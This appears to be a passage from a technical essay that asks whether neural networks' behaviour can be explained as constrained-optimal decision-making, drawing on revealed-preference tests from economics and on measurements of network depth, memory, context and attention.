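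For example, suppose someone sees one ball and has to guess whether it came from urn A, where 80% of the balls are red, or urn B, where 80% are blue. Guessing A after a red ball and B after a blue one is right 80% of the time with either urn, and it is the best rule if the prior probability of urn A is between 0.2 and 0.8. Always guessing A is the best rule if that probability is 0.8 or more. Guessing B after red and A after blue is right only 20% of the time with either urn. No prior can justify this last rule, because guessing B after red requires a prior probability of at most 0.2 for urn A, and guessing A after blue requires at least 0.8. An analyst who is free to choose the prior can therefore justify a strong bias, but not a rule that does worse than another with either urn. When a Bayesian model fits behaviour only after the analyst has chosen the prior, the fit may show little more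 than that the behaviour is admissible.

An analyst who can also choose the goal can excuse the third person by supposing that this person wants to be wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies the general problem by dividing a person into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. This is the trivial construction again, with a planner in place of a limit. Watching the person in more situations does not help, since the planner can reproduce whatever they do there too.

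The same behaviour also fits a perfectly rational planner whose reward function gives one point for each action the person takes. It fits a planner that always picks the worst action equally well, if the rewards have the opposite sign. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not rule out these contrived explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the contrived ones contain little else. A realistic description of someone's goals and biases would probably be longer.

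This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that simplicity alone can identify a goal. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions beyond what behaviour shows. They mention resource rationality as a possible source of these assumptions, but consider it extremely difficult to apply and object that it would treat people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. With a trained network, an analyst can at least look up the training loss.

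### One cost for several tasks

The trivial construction works because the analyst makes up a new cost for each behaviour. The construction is harder when a single cost has to explain behaviour in several tasks, a case economists have studied as rational inattention. In their models, a person first decides how closely to examine a situation, given that examining it has a cost, and then chooses the action that looks best.

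*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) derives a test that does not depend on the form of the cost. The analyst needs at least two tasks with different rewards and must know the reward for each action in each state. The data are the frequencies P_i(a, s), where P_i(a, s) is the share of trials in task i in which the state is s and the person chooses action a. The reward for that combination is u_i(a, s).

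The first condition, which comes from earlier work by Caplin and Daniel Martin, is no improving action switches. For every task i and every pair of actions a and b:

Σ_s P_i(a, s) · u_i(a, s) ≥ Σ_s P_i(a, s) · u_i(b, s)

The condition is that the person could not have earned more by choosing b whenever they chose a. Someone who picks the right one of two options only 30% of the time fails it, because reversing every choice would make them right 70% of the time.

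The second condition is no improving attention cycles. It uses the most that the person could earn in task i with the information they gathered in task j:

G(i, j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_s P_j(a, s) · u_i(b, s)

For any cycle of tasks 1, 2, …, J, the condition is:

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) + … + G(J, J) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 3) + … + G(J, 1)

In words, passing the attention strategies around the cycle cannot increase the total reward. If K_i is the cost of the strategy used in task i, then optimality in task 1 requires G(1, 1) − K_1 ≥ G(1, 2) − K_2, and similarly for the other tasks. Adding these inequalities cancels the costs, because each appears once on each side. If the person learned more than their choices reveal, switching strategies would gain at least as much, so the condition would still be violated. Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that whenever the data satisfy both conditions, some cost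 makes the behaviour optimal. A shared but otherwise unknown cost therefore rules out exactly the data that violate at least one of the two conditions.

Suppose a person does two tasks, each with two equally likely states. A correct guess earns 1 in task A and 2 in task B, and a wrong guess earns nothing. If the person is right 90% of the time in A and 70% in B, their average rewards add up to 0.9 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.3. If they swapped their attention strategies between the tasks, the total would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.5. No fixed cost of attention can explain this behavior. The more accurate strategy is worth using in A only if it costs at most 0.2 more than the less accurate one, but the less accurate one is the better choice in B only if that difference is at least 0.4.

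With 70% accuracy in A and 90% in B, the person earns 2.5. Swapping the two accuracies would earn 2.3, so the behaviour passes, and any cost difference between 0.2 and 0.4 explains it. When tasks differ only in the size of the reward, as these do, the second condition means that accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. A failure would be strong evidence against a shared cost, but passing is weak evidence for one, because almost any theory of motivation predicts that people try harder when more is at stake.

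### Telling a cost from a fixed limit

A hard limit on attention is a special case of a cost, with a price of zero for every strategy within the limit and an infinite price beyond it. If the limit is the same in every task, a strategy that the person used in one task was available in all of them. No single switch should then help, let alone a full cycle:

G(i, i) ≥ G(i, j) for every pair of tasks i and j

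Caplin, Martin and colleagues prove in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2026) that data fit some fixed limit if and only if they meet this stricter condition. In the two-task example, the condition requires equal accuracy in A and B, so accuracies of 70% and 90% violate it, whichever task has the higher accuracy.

Caplin, Martin and colleagues then applied the condition to existing experiments. In one by Dean and Neligh, 52 people saw displays of 100 balls and judged whether 51 were red and 49 blue, or the reverse. A correct answer could earn a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, depending on the trial. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 67% to 71%, 72% and 75%. A shared cost can explain this rise, but a fixed limit cannot (p < 0.01). In an experiment by Dewan and Neligh, people judged the size of an angle, and larger rewards did not clearly improve their performance. Those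 results are compatible with a fixed limit, although the analyst still has to infer its size from the behaviour.

These results matter for the just-so-story objection because one whole class of accounts failed even though the analysts had chosen nothing to fit the data. To defend the fixed limit in the ball task, an analyst would have to say that it changes with the reward, and it would then no longer be fixed.

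### An early test on image classifiers

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied Caplin and Dean's two conditions to neural networks. They trained five well-known image-recognition designs, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. For each design, they compared 20 networks trained for different numbers of passes through the training pictures, from 10 to 200. They repeated this with three schedules for how quickly training changes the weights. The analysis treats the 20 networks as separate decision-makers with the same cost of information but different rewards.

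Every group of networks passed. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also calculated how much stricter the conditions could become before a group failed, relative to the size of the rewards. This margin averaged about 0.0087. In a second version of the test, the 20 networks had to share one reward function, although each could have its own penalty for using information. All groups passed this version too, with an average margin of about 0.0004. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy concluded that the model fits the networks' decisions robustly.

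However, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy did not know the rewards, which Caplin and Dean take as given, so they fitted the rewards along with the costs. For each network, they fitted 100 rewards, one for each combination of true class and predicted class, and one cost, which makes 2,020 free parameters for a group of 20 networks. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, acknowledged that the test "loses specificity" when the analyst knows neither the rewards nor the costs. For instance, constant rewards and a cost of zero satisfy both conditions for any data.

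The two-task example shows how easily a system far from optimal could pass. Accuracies of 90% in A and 70% in B fail because a correct guess is worth more in B. An analyst who does not know the rewards can assume that A had the larger one, and then the same accuracies pass. The analyst can do the same for 20 networks by rewarding only correct answers and assigning larger rewards to the more accurate networks. Both conditions then hold for any set of accuracies, provided that the class a network predicts is always the most likely one given that prediction.

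If someone replaced 30% of a good classifier's answers with random ones, the damaged classifier would not be the best available, since the original is better and needs no extra work. But when the damaged classifier answered "cat", it would still usually be right, so the two classifiers together would pass the test, with the damaged one appearing to get a smaller reward for correct answers. They would also pass the version with a shared reward function, because the analyst could assume that information was harder for the damaged classifier to get.

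A large margin does not solve this problem. The margin is zero for networks that guess at random, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy describe it as a measure of how informative the decisions are. It therefore partly reflects how well the networks classify pictures, which was not in doubt. The experiment also could not show whether networks learn more about whatever matters more to their score, because the networks within a group differed in training time but not in what their training rewarded.

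Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also tried to predict new results. They trained networks on pictures with 11 levels of added noise, fitted the model, and predicted the accuracy for each class at the ten levels halfway between those. The average error was between 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points, depending on the design. These were real predictions, but averaging the measured accuracies at the two neighboring levels might have done as well, and they report no such comparison.

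*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) later extended the method to language models. It also fits both the rewards and the costs, so the same objection applies if a model passes the test.

### A test with a known goal

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, fixed the main weakness by using the training loss as the goal and varying it themselves. They trained CheXNeXt, a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, to recognise pneumonia. Only about 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays had a pneumonia label. They trained three versions, giving pneumonia cases a weight of 0.7, 0.9 or 0.99 in the loss and the other X-rays the remaining weight. For each version, they averaged the predictions of many training runs to reduce random variation.

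The loss determines how a network should report what it has learned. With a weight of 0.9, for example, an X-ray with a 50% chance of showing pneumonia should get a score of 90%, because the loss penalizes a missed case nine times as heavily as a false alarm. The actual scores were close to the calculated ones for all three weights. This supports the counterpart of the first condition, and the analysts could not have adjusted the reward to produce the match.

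The assumption of a fixed limit failed (p = 0.001). After adjusting the scores for the different weights, Caplin, Martin and Marx found that the networks trained with a weight of 0.7 had the lowest loss by all three measures. Even when the loss was measured with a weight of 0.99, theirs was 0.01365, compared with 0.01370 for the networks trained with that weight. The difference is small, but it refutes the assumption in the most direct way, because networks of the same design did better at the same task. The comparison used X-rays that the networks had not seen in training, so it does not show that training failed to minimise the loss on its own examples.

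The explanation that all the networks shared the same learning cost passed the test. Networks trained with a weight of 0.99 would have done better with what the 0.7 networks had learned, but the 0.7 networks would have lost more from the reverse switch than the 0.99 networks gained. The 0.7 networks may therefore have learned something more costly. Caplin, Martin and Marx point out that the explanation would have failed if the same three things had been learned by the three sets of networks in any other arrangement. The test could therefore have failed, but there are only six arrangements, so a random one would pass one time in six. The result was also close, since only 53% of the samples satisfied the condition exactly when they redrew the data at random many times.

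It is also unclear what this cost would be. Caplin, Martin and Marx call it a pseudo-cost and say it may be unrelated to the resources used to run the algorithm. A training procedure that learns less from heavily weighted examples could produce the same pattern without any shortage of layers, precision or memory. So even with a shared cost, a failure to find the best network can be mistaken for a sensible use of limited resources.

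*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures of training with unequal weights. In both of its main applications, it finds that it would be better to ignore during training that some errors are worse than others, and to adjust the predictions for this afterwards. A system that picked the best option from a fixed set would gain nothing from this two-step procedure.

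### How much each restriction rules out

A shared cost of unknown form leaves a great deal open. In the two-task example, it rules out half of all pairs of accuracies between 50% and 100%, namely those in which the person does worse for the larger reward. Specifying the form of the cost rules out far more. Economists often assume that the cost is proportional to mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the state, measured in bits. For two equally likely states and a reward r for a correct guess, the best accuracy p then satisfies:

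p / (1 − p) = 2^(r/λ)

Here λ is the penalty per bit. Doubling the reward squares the odds of being right. A person with 70% accuracy in A has odds of 7 to 3, so with double the reward in B, their odds should be 49 to 9, or about 84% accuracy. An accuracy of 90% in B would contradict this account, though a shared penalty of unknown form would allow it.

The ball experiment shows how demanding such a prediction can be. People were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned a 5% chance of the prize. If the effort required were proportional to mutual information, raising the chance to 40% should have increased their accuracy to over 99%, but it rose only to 71%. Averaging over people who differ greatly in how much effort the same information takes would weaken the prediction, but the gap is very large. These data easily pass Caplin and Dean's test, but they are a serious problem for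 one popular version of the theory.

A fixed hard limit of unknown size allows any accuracy in A and B, as long as it is the same in both. If the analyst knows the size of the limit, only one pair of accuracies remains possible. For example, a person who can take in at most 0.28 bits per trial can be right at most about 80% of the time, and the best use of that capacity gives that accuracy in both tasks.

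| What the analyst specifies beforehand | Accuracies allowed in A and B |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each task can have its own cost | Any pair from 50% upwards |
| One cost for both tasks, of unknown form | Any pair with B at least as high as A |
| Cost proportional to mutual information, at an unknown price | One value in B for each value in A, such as 84% for 70% |
| The same cost, at a price of 1 per bit | 67% and 80% |
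| One hard limit for both tasks, of unknown size | Any two equal values |
| A hard limit of 0.28 bits in both tasks | 80% and 80% |

All the rows assume that the analyst knows the rewards. A known hard limit can rule something out even when the analyst doesn't know them. The economist Sydney Afriat's result about shoppers is an example. The analyst knows the prices and the budget, and assumes only that the shopper prefers more of each good to less. Krishnamurthy uses Afriat's result to detect goal-directed behaviour in radar systems.

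Suppose a shopper has $10 a day. On Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. On each day the shopper could have bought the other day's purchase for $8, with $2 left over, so no consistent taste for apples and loaves can explain both choices. But if the shop sold only apples, spending the whole budget would always be optimal, and we could learn nothing about the shopper's tastes even if we knew the exact budget.

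## Which of a network's resources are known, and in what sense

How much an analyst can find out about a neural network's limits depends on who trained the network and what they published. A researcher who builds a small network knows almost everything about it. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the trained weights but usually keeps the training data private. A closed commercial model runs only on servers that its developer controls, and outsiders may not know how many layers it has.

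### What is on record

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained small transformers to predict symbols from random sources. They chose the loss, the number of layers and the rule that generates each training sequence, so nobody has to infer these from the networks' behaviour.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a well-documented open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek published it with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that gives most of the architecture in exact numbers. Far less is public about closed models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

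| Part | Small research network | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Typical closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss function | Known exactly | Known for the main stage of training, with other objectives afterwards | Known in outline |
| Training data | The experimenter's own sampling rule | 33 trillion tokens, not public | Not public |
| Depth | Chosen, such as 2, 4 or 8 layers | 61 layers | Often secret |
| Width | Chosen | 7,168 | Often secret |
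| Heads | Chosen | 128 per layer | Often secret |
| Precision | Chosen, usually 16 or 32 bits | 4 bits for most weights | Often secret |
| Context window | Chosen | 1 million tokens | Advertised |
| Training steps | Logged | At least 350,000 | Often secret |

The number of steps for DeepSeek-V4-Pro follows from dividing the 33 trillion tokens by the largest batch, which was 94.4 million tokens.

Even exact figures can overstate the resources a network uses for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, but each layer contains 384 alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only six of them for each token, plus one block that all tokens share. The network therefore processes each token with about 49 billion weights, or 3% of the total. Its context window is also restricted. Many layers condense every four tokens into one entry and let each token draw on at most 1,024 of these entries,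 plus the latest 128 tokens. A text of a million tokens yields about 250,000 entries, so any given token in such a layer has no access to most of the text. Other layers cover the whole text but condense every 128 tokens into one entry. An explanation based on unrestricted access to a million tokens would therefore have the wrong limit.

A developer can release a network's weights without disclosing its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but Stanford CRFM scored them 32 and 26 out of 100 for transparency, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* describes the entire industry as opaque about training data and training compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a rare exception, in which the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code, logs and intermediate versions from every stage of training the Olmo 3 models, the larger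 of which has 32 billion weights.

### How training can supply the goal, the prior and the likelihood

Bowers and Davis complained that Bayesian modellers could adjust the utility function, the prior and the likelihood to fit the data. In Feder and Urbanke's experiments, the training set-up fixes all three. The negative of the loss is the utility. The distribution from which they draw a new source for each sequence is the prior, and the rule by which that source produces symbols is the likelihood. The best prediction then follows from Bayes' rule:

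P(b | x) = Σ_θ π(θ) · P_θ(x, b) / Σ_θ π(θ) · P_θ(x)

Here x is the sequence so far, b is a possible next symbol, θ runs over the possible sources, and π(θ) is the probability of drawing source θ. No predictor that sees the same symbols has a lower expected loss, and the calculation does not use the network's behaviour.

Feder and Urbanke also changed the prior to see whether the network's behaviour would change with it. They trained one two-layer network on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, which is the urn task in another form, and a second on coins for which every bias was equally likely. After ten heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives an 80% chance of another with the first prior and 11/12, or about 92%, with the second. When they tested both networks on coins of the first kind, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close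 to the 2.290-bit difference between the two ideal predictors. An analyst who explained the second network's answers by assuming a prior of only 20% and 80% coins would contradict the training record.

The training objective of a large language model is also known, as Ku and colleagues point out, but the prior and the likelihood are harder to recover. An analyst can count how often a phrase occurs in the nearly six trillion tokens on which Olmo 3 trained, but has to make assumptions about the distribution of authors, topics and events that produced the text, which nobody can write down. If a model's training data are secret, the analyst has to guess the frequencies too.

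The goal also becomes less clear after the first stage of training. Ettinger and colleagues produced the reasoning version of Olmo 3 by training on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with rewards for good answers. DeepSeek trained separate specialist networks for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one network to match their outputs. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, the network being trained also scored answers against written criteria, and training changed how it scored as well as how it answered. The resulting goal is not written in any formula, because part of it is in the weights. Using the training loss as the goal is therefore easiest to justify for a network that has completed only the first stage.

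### Four senses in which a resource can be known

A network's resources can be known in four senses. The first is knowing the nominal resource, which is given in the specification, such as 61 layers or 4-bit weights. No setting of the weights can exceed it, but a trained network may use much less. The second is knowing the effective resource, the amount the network uses, which has to be measured. The third is being able to change the resource while holding everything else fixed, and the fourth is being able to express it as a term in the explanation.

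Networks differ from people most in how freely their resources can be changed. A psychologist can distract or hurry people, but cannot remove part of someone's memory, return them to infancy and repeat the same upbringing. With a small network, researchers can change a resource, for instance by adding layers, and retrain on the same data as often as they like.

Feder and Urbanke did this with a source of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of simpler ones. With two layers, the largest gap between the network's loss and the ideal was 0.124 bits per symbol. In two four-layer networks trained on the same number of sequences, the largest gaps were 0.044 and 0.049 bits, so a lack of capacity had caused more than half of the two-layer network's shortfall. In a harder version, the pairing of symbols changed from one sequence to the next. Eight-layer networks came close to the ideal and two-layer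 networks did not, but the eight-layer networks had also trained on four times as many sequences, so their advantage could be due to depth, training, or both.

A researcher who varies depth also has to choose whether to hold width or the number of weights fixed, because adding layers of the same width adds weights. Keeping the number of weights constant requires making the network narrower. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) describes a network with 10 layers and a width of 8,192 that has about as many weights as one with 80 layers and a width of 2,900. The deeper network might do better because of its depth, or worse because it is narrower. An analyst who wants to isolate depth should compare networks both at equal width and at equal numbers of weights.

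Skipping a layer in a trained network is easier than retraining without it, but it only shows how much that network relies on the layer. A network trained without the layer might have distributed that layer's computation across the others, so only retraining provides evidence about the claim that no network with fewer layers could do better.

Retraining a large model is expensive. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-V4-Pro can give it less text or round its weights further, but probably can't retrain it with 60 layers.

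Some resources are hard to express as constraints in an optimality account, even when they are exactly specified and easy to change. A context window is easy to express, as in the urn task with a one-ball memory. Precision is fairly easy too, because a network can store at most its number of weights times the bits per weight. Depth is much harder, because in general nobody can list the functions that two layers can compute or find the best one. Theorists have worked out what a network of a given depth cannot do on some simple tasks, but for ordinary text, nobody can yet derive a particular pattern of errors from the fact that a network has 61 layers.

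### Stored bits and overlapping features

A network with a million 16-bit weights cannot store more than 16 million bits. To find out how much such networks store in practice, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained them on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no pattern, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount stored is:

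bits stored = bits in the data − bits needed to encode the data with the network's help

As the training set grew, this amount rose and then levelled off, and Morris and colleagues took the plateau to be the network's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit precision across networks with one to eight layers and widths of 32 to 256. Doubling the precision therefore raised capacity by only 9%. An analyst who counted every bit of every weight as usable memory would overestimate capacity more than fourfold at 16 bits and more than eightfold at 32.

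The result also varies with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for networks that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for large sets of invented facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France". An analyst free to choose any of these figures after seeing the behaviour could vary the assumed memory by a factor of more than four.

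How much a network stores also depends on how it is trained. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks stored about 2 bits per weight when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw it 100 times. Basareh and colleagues looked for the smallest width at which a one-layer network could memorise a given set of facts perfectly. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier studies had, doubling the number of facts multiplied the required width by about 1.7. When they tuned several more training settings, doubling a large set of facts added only about two dimensions to the required width. The narrower networks could already memorise the facts, but the first training procedure had failed to find the right weights.

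*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses such figures to estimate the size of closed models from how many facts they recall. It cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, which alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two. An analyst also could not use the estimated size as a known limit to explain why a model fails to recall facts, because the size was calculated partly from those failures.

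Width is an equally poor measure of how many features a network can represent. A list of 19 numbers has 19 dimensions, but a network can use it to represent more than 19 features by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If only one feature is present at a time, even two dimensions are enough for 100 features, because 100 points can be spaced evenly around a circle and each will still be the best match for its own direction. The directions become harder to tell apart as their number grows or the precision falls, and the features interfere with one another when several are present at once.

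In the largest experiment by Basareh and colleagues, a network of width about 19 memorised 49,920 facts, which required it to distinguish more than 16,000 tokens. This would be impossible under an account that allowed only one feature per dimension. The network still needed a separate list of about 19 numbers for each token, and these lists made up 99% of its weights.

### Layers that contribute little

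Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the list of numbers that represents a token. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied these additions in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Around the middle of the network, layers switch from mainly removing earlier information to reinforcing it. Hu and colleagues count the layers up to this switch as the effective depth. A 64-layer model had an effective depth of 43 on a test of everyday language understanding.

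They also converted each layer's list directly into a prediction and looked for the layer where these predictions began to resemble the final one. This gave an effective depth of 61 for the same model and test. Both measures are reasonable, so an analyst has to choose between 43 and 61 before seeing the behaviour. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable. For a model with 28 layers, one measure gave 20 on language understanding, 24 on competition mathematics and 1 on school mathematics.

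Layers that make small changes may still be useful. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that most middle layers change a token's list of numbers by similar, small amounts, and that these changes shrink as networks get deeper. They also fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and data to the losses of about 200 models. The depth term was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the depth would roughly halve that part of the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that many layers make similar estimates whose errors partly cancel, although *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain why the layers behave alike. If Liu and colleagues are right, an account that treats 40 layers as 40 distinct steps of reasoning misdescribes what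 most layers do.

More layers can also make the trained network worse. *The Depth Delusion* reports that at a width of 512, performance declines beyond 16 layers. The decline must come from training rather than the architecture, because an extra layer could add zero and leave the predictions unchanged. The best 32-layer network is therefore at least as good as the best 16-layer network. This means the trained 32-layer network is far from its constrained optimum, and any explanation that assumes it reached that optimum is wrong.

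### Usable and advertised context

In 2024 the RULER test found that few models could effectively use more than half the context their developers claimed. Context windows have since grown to as much as a million tokens, but models still become less accurate on long inputs. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests models that act as agents, and in its easiest setting the description of their environment is 8,000 tokens long. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 96% accuracy there, but accuracy dropped quickly across models as the description grew. A provider can also set a narrower window than the model allows, as *You don't need long context* (2026) notes, so the nominal figure may be wrong for a particular service.

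How much of its advertised window a model can use depends on the task, so no single smaller, measured figure can replace the advertised one. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models about 128,000 tokens of random words and asked them to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, succeeded 97% of the time. Jain and Velingker then added eight near misses, each with one pair of words swapped, while keeping the text the same length. The model succeeded 1% of the time when the near misses were scattered through the text and 98% of the time when they were clustered around the correct answer.

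Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, found a much milder effect of the same kind in 6,550 questions about real documents. When the relevant passages were close together, scores were about 1.1 percentage points lower for documents at the 75th percentile of length than for those at the 25th. The difference was 2.0 points when the passages were far apart.

In a simple enough case, the effective context follows from the data. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer that sees ℓ examples of a linear relationship and has to predict a new case. If the examples resemble one another, they carry less information, and the network performs as if it had seen a smaller number of independent examples:

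ℓ_eff = ℓ · (1 + ρ) / (k + ρ)

ρ is the variance of the noise in the answers, and k measures the correlation between examples and equals 1 when they are independent. Suppose the examples come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two in a group. Then k is 1 + 4 × 0.5² = 2, and if ρ is 0.5, 100 examples are equivalent to 60 independent ones. The formula requires fairly weak correlations and a new case that is independent of the examples, but it also closely matched experiments with more realistic transformers. None of its terms come from the network's behaviour, so this effective resource is as good as one in the specification.

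### Limits without prices

A network's architecture sets hard limits on its resources but does not determine λ, the penalty per unit of resource use. A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, whether or not the later layers improve the prediction. Weights that use all the layers require no more computation than weights that leave half of them idle, and if both predict equally well, the training loss is the same. The penalty for using a layer, head or dimension that the network already has is therefore zero. An analyst who says that a network found a shallow solution because a deeper one carried too high a penalty is assuming a penalty that is not in the specification.

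Trained networks may still favour simple solutions, because training can reach some functions much more easily than others. Feder and Urbanke describe this by treating the architecture as a prior over predictors, so that a predictor with a low prior probability counts as complex and is harder to learn. These probabilities are not in any specification, so an analyst has to estimate them, for instance by fitting a complexity penalty to the network's behaviour. The penalty is then a free parameter again.

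Developers record the exact strength of some penalties used in training. DeepSeek used a weight decay of 0.1, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, and a small penalty for sending too much of a text to the same experts. These penalties apply to large weights and uneven use of the experts, and there is no general rule for converting them into a penalty per layer or per stored bit.

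### Extra computation from generated text

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, each token it writes goes back through all the layers, so the longest possible chain of computational steps is roughly the number of layers times the number of tokens written. With 61 layers, 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow about 61,000 steps in sequence. But the last layer's result can reach the first layer of the next pass only through the choice of a token, and a choice among 130,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits.

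Hu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions that had learned to write long chains of reasoning, and found no clear increase in effective depth. They attribute the better reasoning to the longer text, not to deeper computation for each token. In Jain and Velingker's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 found the alphabetical words 97% of the time with reasoning and 25% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved from 62% to 92% when they raised its output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Researchers therefore have to hold the amount of generated text fixed, or allow none, before they can attribute a failure to a lack of layers.

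A training objective can also penalize the length of generated text. DeepSeek trained its specialists in three modes of reasoning, with a different length penalty for each, and the modes produced different amounts of text. Because the penalty on this resource is part of the training objective, an analyst who knows its size can use it as λ without fitting anything. But DeepSeek then trained the final model to imitate the specialists, using an objective with no length penalty.

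## Predictions derived from the architecture before the result is known

Suppose an analyst claims that a two-layer network makes the same errors as the best possible two-layer network. To check, the analyst trains twenty more networks of the same design on the same data, picks the one with the lowest loss, and finds the same errors. This agreement is almost guaranteed, whether or not any of the networks is close to the optimum, because a training procedure that falls short once will probably fall short in the same way again. Such a comparison can therefore do little to support the claim, though it can count against it, as it did when Caplin, Martin and Marx found X-ray classifiers of the same design that did better at the same task.

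To support the claim, the analyst has to calculate the constrained optimum from the loss, the data distribution and the architecture, independently of training. This means describing every function the architecture can compute, working out the average loss of each, and proving which has the lowest, which is feasible only for small cases. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that the loss is not convex even for one simplified attention layer, so a search that always moves downhill could stop at a point that is not the lowest. They identify the best weights for one layer, and for two layers under extra restrictions on the weights. For deeper networks they find only critical points, where the loss is locally flat, and these may not be optimal. These results all concern artificial data with a known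 distribution, whereas the distribution of ordinary text is unknown.

### The best single layer of linear attention

The clearest case is linear regression from examples in the input. Each sequence has its own hidden list of d coefficients, w, and contains n examples. Each example pairs an input x_i, a list of d numbers, with an answer y_i = w · x_i + noise, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The network receives the examples and a new input x, and must predict the answer to x. The entries of w and of the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance s.

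The network is a single head of linear attention. Ordinary attention scores how well each earlier position matches the current one, then applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores as they are. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove that the best layer of this kind makes the prediction

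ŷ = η · Σ y_i (x_i · x)

The layer multiplies each known answer by how well its input matches the new one, then adds up the results. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction. If all the coefficients start at zero, a step in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error on the examples changes them to η Σ y_i x_i, where η is the step size.

The proof starts from the unrestricted optimum, ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to the examples while keeping them small. Mahankali and colleagues show that the layer's loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the coefficients implied by its predictions and the ridge coefficients. The layer cannot make this distance zero, because ridge regression requires inverting a matrix and linear attention can only multiply and add. Mahankali and colleagues then replace the ridge coefficients with those from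 one gradient step, and prove that this changes the loss by a constant that does not depend on the layer's weights.

Two symmetries justify the replacement. The data are equally probable if the signs of all the answers are reversed, so many terms average to zero. They are also equally probable if all the inputs are rotated, which leaves only the step size to determine. Some setting of the weights produces the gradient step exactly, so the new distance can reach zero, its minimum. Every optimal layer therefore makes the same predictions, although the weights can differ. For example, doubling one matrix and halving another can leave the predictions unchanged.

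A short calculation gives the step size and the error. The error, measured against the answer without noise, is the average squared distance between η Σ y_i x_i and w. Expanding the square gives

error = d − 2η · nd + η² · nd(n + d + 1 + s)

The first term is the average squared length of w. The second comes from the overlap between w and Σ y_i x_i, to which each example contributes d on average. The third contains the average squared length of Σ y_i x_i. Each of the n(n − 1) pairings of two different examples contributes d to it, and each example paired with itself contributes d(d + 2 + s), which makes nd(n + d + 1 + s) in total. The error is lowest when

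η = 1 / (n + d + 1 + s)

and it is then

error = d(d + 1 + s) / (n + d + 1 + s)

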